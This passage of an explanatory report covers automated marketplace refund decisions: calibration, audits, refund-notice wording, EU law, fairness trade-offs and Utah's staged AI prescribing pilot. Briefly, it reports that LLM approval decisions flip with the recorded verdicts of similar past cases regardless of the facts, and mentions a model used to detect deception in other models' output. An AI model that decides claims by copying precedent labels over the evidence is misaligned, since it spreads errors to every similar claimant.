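The last column, from Thompson and Newman's experiment, may overstate how much safer words are than numbers. Participants may have agreed with statements that resembled what the expert had told them, and the false statements contained numbers, so they looked less familiar to people who had seen only words. In another experiment, 84% of people who read the evidence in words missed the fallacy, compared with 93% for likelihood ratios and 74% for match probabilities. Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best.

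The forensic scale would be especially misleading in a refund notice. The scale was built for evidence such as DNA, so a courier's record with a likelihood ratio of 8 counts as "weak or limited" support. Yet that record is enough to turn a refusal at a probability of 0.3 into a refund. A marketplace that used the label would tell the buyer that her best evidence was weak, and she might well conclude that it counted against her.

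Explaining the ratio doesn't seem to help much either. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025), participants watched a video of an expert testifying, with or without an explanation of the ratio. Excluding people whose answers were ambiguous, only 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation changed their odds by the ratio the expert gave, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. Answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy for 13% of the people who heard the explanation and 17% of those who didn't, too small a difference to count as evidence of a benefit.

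A marketplace can tell the buyer how often claims with similar evidence turn out to be true, instead of reporting likelihood ratios. That figure already combines the evidence with the base rate, so she doesn't have to calculate anything.

### How people read a model's confidence

People can't see a language model's internal probabilities, so they judge its confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 Americans and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer to a question, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

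Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The experiment exaggerates this a little, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and participants had no way to know that. But participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one answer was right and another was wrong, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

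The researchers then had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

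However, this did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model, even when they could tell it was unsure. A buyer is in the same position if she learns that the decision to refuse her was uncertain but not what she could do about it.

The most recent large experiment found much smaller effects. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with a sentence on how much they agreed. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants who saw a percentage trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw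 a label. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer measurably affected their trust.

The experiment shows that people hardly react to a confidence marker, even a low one. A marketplace therefore can't assume that putting "30%" at the bottom of a notice conveys how doubtful the decision was. The experiment doesn't show that accurate confidence figures are useless. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the figures couldn't have helped anyone spot a mistake.

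Adding detail can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors. Marking the relationships between facts led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Marking the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final decisions. These results are a reason to tell a buyer in a refund notice which specific record she can ask for, instead of attaching a confidence score to every sentence.

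### What European law requires

Under EU data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's highest court explained what this means in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too risky. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

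The court held that she was entitled to a concise and understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

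The suggested explanation resembles the test of changing one fact in a claim and checking whether the score changes, so a marketplace that already runs such tests has much of what it needs to explain its decisions. The law may not give a buyer this right over a £60 refusal, because the effect on her may not be significant enough. A ban from the marketplace is more likely to qualify, particularly if she sells there for a living.

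Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and some that help judges or arbitrators decide disputes. The right could well cover decisions by an AI arbitrator, but it probably doesn't cover those by a marketplace's own refund system.

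This right was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to systems on this list. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, but it covers only systems that the chapter classifies as high-risk, so in practice people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

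### Two notices for the same claim

Suppose a courier scanned a parcel as delivered, and the buyer reported it missing the next morning. The scan alone would put the probability that her claim is true at about 0.2, and her prompt report raises it to 0.3. The threshold is 0.5, so the marketplace refuses the refund. A poor notice might read:

> Our AI estimates a 70% chance that your parcel was delivered. Our courier scans only 14% of missing parcels as delivered, and the evidence for your account is weak. We have therefore rejected your claim, and this decision is final.

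Every figure in this notice is correct. But the buyer may take "70% confident" to mean that someone has checked, and the 14% invites the prosecutor's fallacy. "Weak support" refers to her prompt report, which helps her, though she will probably think it counts against her. She doesn't learn what standard she had to meet or that a record is missing. A better notice would read:

> We have not refunded your £60 because the evidence we have is not strong enough to establish that your parcel never arrived. We have not found that you were dishonest, and this refusal will not go on your fraud record. The courier scanned the parcel as delivered at 2:12 pm on March 3. You reported it missing the next morning, which supports your claim. Couriers do make mistakes, but most disputed parcels with a delivery scan turn out to have arrived. We refund buyers when it is more likely than not that the parcel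 never arrived. About 30 in every 100 claims with evidence like yours turn out to be true, so your claim did not meet that standard. We do not have a photograph of the delivery, and the courier has not replied when asked where its driver stopped. If its record shows that the driver did not stop at your address, that would normally be enough for a refund. We will reopen your case ourselves if the record arrives. You can also send us other evidence, such as doorbell footage. An automated system made this decision. You can appeal for free by replying to this message by April 8. A member of staff who can change the decision will review it, and you can ask us for the records we used.

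The notice gives the standard before the probability so the buyer can compare the two. It expresses the probability as a count of claims, not as the system's confidence. It also gives the missing record's likely effect, so she can act on the doubt. The seller should get a similar notice whenever the marketplace grants a refund, because 120 of the 300 refunds granted at a probability of 0.6 go to buyers whose parcels arrived.

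The better notice is also about five times as long as the poor one. Since longer explanations made people trust wrong answers more, it could persuade some buyers with true claims to give up. None of the experiments tested refund notices, so the marketplace should test different versions and compare who appeals. Of the 200 buyers refused at 0.3, 60 have true claims. If a vague notice leads a quarter of the 200 to appeal, staff get 50 appeals, 15 of them from buyers who are owed money. If a clearer notice leads half of the 60 and a tenth of the other 140 to appeal, staff get 44 appeals, 30 of them from buyers who are owed money.

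## Test the system before and after it decides real cases

A marketplace has to compare its model's scores with what happened to real parcels before it can honestly tell a buyer that about 30 in every 100 claims like hers turn out to be true, because those scores are often too high or too low. It also has to keep checking after launch, since claims and the people who make them change.

### Calibration next to the threshold

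Suppose the marketplace tests its model on 1,000 past claims whose outcomes it knows. The claims scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 are true at exactly those rates, but only 135 of the 300 claims scored 0.6 are true, or 45%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the score and the observed frequency. Here 30% of the claims are off by 15 points, so the error is 4.5 points, which looks respectable. But with a threshold of 0.5, the marketplace refunds all 300 claims scored 0.6 and makes 165 mistakes, when refusing them would have made 135.

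The same error in another band could be harmless. If the scores at 0.6 were right but only 300 of the 400 claims scored at 0.9 were true, the average gap would grow to 6 points, but no verdict would change.

A cruder test that compares only the average score with the overall share of true claims can miss the problem altogether. If 45 more claims in the other three bands had been true, the total would be back at 610 and the two figures would match exactly. Undisputed orders also distort the average gap, as they do specificity. Adding 99,000 of them, correctly scored near zero, would shrink the gap from 4.5 points to less than 0.05. The marketplace should therefore leave them out and report the bands on each side of the threshold separately.

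*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. Jev is a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and the study used it to detect faults such as deception in the output of other language models. The average gap was 4.7 points across all the test sets together, but the median gap within a single test set was 16.8 points, when chance alone would have produced about 7. Jev ranked cases well, but its average probability was often too high or too low for a given test set. A refund model could likewise be calibrated for all goods together but too generous for phones and too strict for furniture.

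Checking one band can take hundreds of cases. If the true figure for the band at 0.6 is 45%, a sample of 100 claims, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, is enough to show that 60% is wrong but not whether the true figure is above or below 50%. Settling that would take about 380 claims.

### Measures designed for decisions

Real scores rarely fall into four neat bands. A model may give one claim 0.613 and the next 0.618, so no score occurs often enough to be compared with an observed frequency. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that expected calibration error is then very hard to estimate from data, although a low value would guarantee good decisions.

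Distance from calibration, the smallest average change in the scores that would make them calibrated, is easier to estimate. But it can be tiny even when the decisions are bad. Suppose, in an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, that 750 true claims score 0.749, 250 untrue ones score 0.751, and the threshold for accepting a claim is 0.75. Moving every score by 0.001, to 0.75, would make the model perfectly calibrated, yet all 1,000 verdicts are wrong.

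Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which multiplies the average gap in every range of scores by the share of cases in that range and takes the largest result. In the parcel test, the largest result comes from the band at 0.6, where 0.3 × 0.15 gives 0.045. They prove that this figure limits how much the marketplace could gain by switching to any other rule that never treats a higher score less favourably than a lower one. The measure can also be estimated from a reasonable amount of data. But because it weights gaps by the share of cases, a 15-point error affecting 30 claims in 1,000 contributes only 0.0045. The error affects each of those 30 buyers as much as it would in a larger group, so the marketplace should also report the gap itself.

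In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee against every alternative rule, including odd ones that refund claims only when the score is in the middle of the range. They start from Calibration Decision Loss, the most that anyone who trusted the scores could have gained by changing their decisions in hindsight. No finite sample can measure this loss directly. If every score is different, someone looking back can pick the best decision for each score from its one known outcome, so even a perfect model appears to have led to bad decisions.

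They propose changing how people use the scores. Roughly, the decision-maker rounds each score before applying the threshold, and their new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, puts an upper bound on the loss from decisions made that way. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another measure meant to be both easy to estimate and useful for decisions. This work is recent, and no measure has become standard. But a marketplace can already apply the rounding advice by sorting its scores into bands, with one boundary at the threshold, and checking each band.

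If a band is wrong, the marketplace can correct the scores or move the threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that either change removes the loss from miscalibration, as long as higher scores still mean higher frequencies. Neither helps if the score is right on average but wrong for some groups, as with the parcels sent to lockers.

### Errors that verdicts hide

All of these tests need claims with known outcomes, but the marketplace's verdicts affect which outcomes it learns. When it refuses a claim, it usually closes the file and never finds out where the parcel went. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Doctors have long known a version of it as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as misjudging a test's accuracy because only selected patients go on to a definitive test. In lending, *Bridging Prediction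 and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing models on approved applicants is misleading about how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

Retraining on the visible outcomes can make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an extreme example. Suppose that everyone who applies for a loan would repay it, but the lender accepts only the 10% of applicants who have some irrelevant trait. All of them repay, so retraining gives the trait as much weight as the model allows, even though it would have no weight if the lender had data on everyone. The paper's remedy is to assume the worst about the missing outcomes, within limits the lender thinks plausible. In a lending simulation, this came close to retraining with complete data, but it depends on the limits being right.

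Appeals reveal only some of the system's errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the marketplace wrongly refuses 70 parcel claims. Suppose 35 come from buyers who write the site's language fluently and 35 from buyers who don't, and that 60% of the first group appeal but only 20% of the second. If every appeal succeeds, the marketplace finds 21 errors in the first group and 7 in the second, and misses the other 42. It might conclude that the system makes a third as many errors for the less fluent buyers, when it makes the same number for both groups. Michigan's agency likewise reversed tens of thousands of MiDAS fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

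### Random audits and blind re-decision

The best remedy is to pick closed cases at random, including refusals that nobody challenged, and investigate them properly. The number needed depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin d:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 gives a 95% chance that the estimate falls within the margin. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the marketplace needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456 cases. It needs nearly the same number whether it decides fifty thousand claims a year or five million. Higher error rates take more cases. For the 23% rate expected in the parcel example, it would need about 1,700 for the same precision.

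An audit that is large enough overall can still be too small for a particular group. If a tenth of buyers live in rural areas, a sample of 456 will include about 46 of them. At a 5% error rate, that means two or three errors, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The marketplace should sample more heavily from small groups and from scores near the threshold, then weight the results to get the overall error rate.

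The people who check the cases should not see the model's score or verdict, because they may go along with it. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a good procedure from an experiment on refunds and insurance claims. Three people read each file independently, without knowing the answer the researchers expected, and could approve, deny or answer "insufficient information". They then agreed on a final answer.

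As with referrals, part of the audit should use evidence that the model didn't have, such as a call to the courier. Where nobody can establish the truth, auditors may have to rely on expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to see whether they would have recovered. It assesses models separately on known outcomes and on experts' guesses, and a marketplace should do the same.

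Auditors' errors also distort the result. If the model and the auditors are each wrong in 5% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, their verdicts will differ in about 9.5% of cases. Treating every difference as the model's error would nearly double its apparent error rate. Having two auditors check some of the same cases shows how often auditors disagree with each other.

### When the claims change

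A threshold that passes its first audit can later stop working, for example because the base rate changes. Suppose the courier becomes more reliable and the share of true claims falls from 61% to 44%, which halves the odds that a claim is true. If the evidence is as informative as before, the odds for each claim halve too. A claim that the model still scores at 0.6 now has a probability of 0.43, so the marketplace should refuse it at a threshold of 0.5. A claim scored at 0.9 now has a probability of 0.82 and still deserves a refund.

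The marketplace can make this correction once audits have measured the new base rate. Estimating the rate from the scores alone is risky. When Guo and colleagues tried a standard method for doing so, Jev's results got worse.

People also learn what changes the score. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish applicants who change only the model's inputs from those who become better risks. A seller who starts photographing deliveries improves the evidence, but a buyer who copies a successful complaint does not.

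Suppose 60 of the 140 buyers whose untrue claims were rated 0.3 discover wording that raises the rating to 0.6. The 0.6 band now contains 360 claims, of which only 180, or 50%, are true. Total errors rise from 230 to 290. The overall share of true claims is still 61%, so a marketplace that watched only this base rate would miss the change. If it also monitored the bands, it might notice that the one just above the threshold had grown by a fifth, or that many of the new claims there used similar phrases. It could then audit that band to find out whether those claims were true.

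### The same mistake in every similar case

Suppose 200 claims a month involve parcels left with a building's concierge, and 20 people decide them. If four of those people misunderstand the rule, about 40 verdicts are wrong, and buyers with the same facts get different answers. This is unfair, but the differences give someone a reason to look into the rule. If one model decides all the claims and misunderstands the rule, all 200 verdicts are wrong in the same way, so there are no such differences to prompt a check.

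The overall error rate may barely reveal a failure confined to one type of case. Getting all 200 concierge claims wrong among 10,000 claims would raise the error rate from 5% to about 7%, a difference that a sample of 456 can barely distinguish from chance. But that sample should include about nine concierge claims, and if all nine were wrong, the problem would be clear. Auditors should therefore count errors for each type of case as well as overall.

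Systems that reuse decisions are more likely to repeat mistakes. Vatsa and Eiers found that a telephone support agent keeps meeting the same situations, so a program can work out the best action for each situation once and reuse it. In their tests, this removed 93% to 98% of calls to the model, and the agent solved more tasks. But a wrong action would also recur each time the situation did. Correcting it once would correct it everywhere, which is harder to do when 20 people make the same mistake.

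A model can also spread a mistake by following past verdicts. Yao and colleagues gave models a refund or claims policy, a borderline request, and three nearly identical past cases. In one example, a customer had played a game for three hours and wanted a refund after an update removed its online mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in all six tries when the past cases were marked as approved, and in none of six when the same cases were marked as denied.

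Across 65 such requests, changing the recorded verdicts raised approvals by about 42 points. In a separate run, the effect was only 9 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request, so the danger is greatest where claims closely resemble each other. Refund claims often do, so one bad verdict could affect many later ones. The marketplace should check each verdict before letting a model use it as a precedent.

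### Equal scores and unequal error rates

An audit may also find that error rates differ between groups, even if the scores are calibrated for each group and the threshold is the same. The table splits the 1,000 parcel claims between two groups of 500 buyers. In both groups, 90% of claims scored 0.9 are true, 60% of claims scored 0.6 are true, and so on. The threshold is 0.5 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
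|---|---|---|
| Claims at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 300, 150, 40, 10 | 100, 150, 160, 90 |
| True claims | 373 | 237 |
| Untrue claims refunded | 90 of 127 (71%) | 70 of 263 (27%) |
| True claims refused | 13 of 373 (3%) | 57 of 237 (24%) |
| Refunds that were correct | 360 of 450 (80%) | 180 of 250 (72%) |

An honest buyer in group B is about seven times as likely to be refused as one in group A, because group B has many more claims with low scores, including true ones.

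A dispute about COMPAS made this problem famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan then proved that both complaints can rarely be met at once. If a score is calibrated in two groups with different base rates, it can't also give true claims the same average score in both groups and untrue claims the same average score in both, unless it predicts perfectly. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for verdicts. If a group's base rate is p, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct is v, and its false negative rate is m, then

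false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

For group A, this gives 2.94 × 0.25 × 0.965, or 71%. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

The marketplace could nearly equalise the error rates by lowering group B's threshold to 0.2. It would then refund 69% of the group's untrue claims and refuse 4% of its true ones, close to the figures for group A. But only 56% of group B's refunds would be correct, total errors would rise from 230 to 294, and buyers with the same score of 0.3 would get different verdicts depending on their group. Discrimination law may also forbid separate thresholds for some groups.

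Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defend a single threshold for this reason, and argue that error rates depend too much on how risk is distributed within a group to show whether a rule is fair. Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that could be a requirement of fairness. Deborah Hellman, by contrast, argues that calibration concerns what we should believe about people, while error rates bear on how we treat them, so a large gap in error rates between groups is at least a sign of possible unfairness. Hellman's distinction fits verdicts well, because a wrongly refused buyer loses money even if the system's scores are well calibrated.

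Nobody disputes the proofs, but people still disagree about which gap matters. Researchers have more recently asked whether anyone can measure the gaps. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that data on accepted people alone can't show the true difference between groups, and considers predicting the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that if earlier decision-makers relied on information missing from the data, researchers may only be able to narrow the answer to a range.

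A marketplace should publish both error rates for each group and find out why the rates differ between groups. Perhaps couriers take fewer photographs in group B's area, so the model has less evidence to distinguish true claims from false ones. Better records could then reduce both kinds of error, which changing the threshold cannot do.

### Staged oversight in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and doctors review them daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

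According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what happened to them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows outside auditors and specifies that the state is not endorsing the technology.

The stages are good for finding common mistakes. If 5% of prescriptions were wrong in a way doctors could recognise, the first 100 patients would almost certainly include at least one such error. But finding no errors in 100 patients would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 patients, and a 55% chance of not appearing in the first 600.

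The weekly samples can detect gradual changes, but slowly. If doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would need about 23 weeks to reach 456. If the error rate rose from 5% to 10%, they would find an average of two errors a week instead of one, and the change could take a couple of months to show up clearly. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, doctors checked the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Separate counts help because a system that does well with one drug may do badly with another.

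Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, but even in a larger sample, agreement wouldn't show that patients had good outcomes. Doctors see the system's choice before they approve a prescription, so their review isn't blind. Like the system, they may also miss a problem that the photograph doesn't show. Weekly check-ins with patients provide some independent evidence, because the company moves people who aren't improving to a clinician. The check-ins provide less evidence about patients who stop responding, and none about people whom the system wrongly turned away.

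Mild acne is a sensible place to start, since a poor choice of cream is usually easy to reverse. A marketplace could similarly start with cheap parcels. Staff would approve every verdict at first, then move to reviewing verdicts afterwards and checking random samples. The marketplace should also decide in advance what would move it back a stage, such as a cluster of similar errors, a band that drifts across the threshold or a new version of the model. A new version would need its own approvals because the first 100 are evidence about the model that produced those verdicts.
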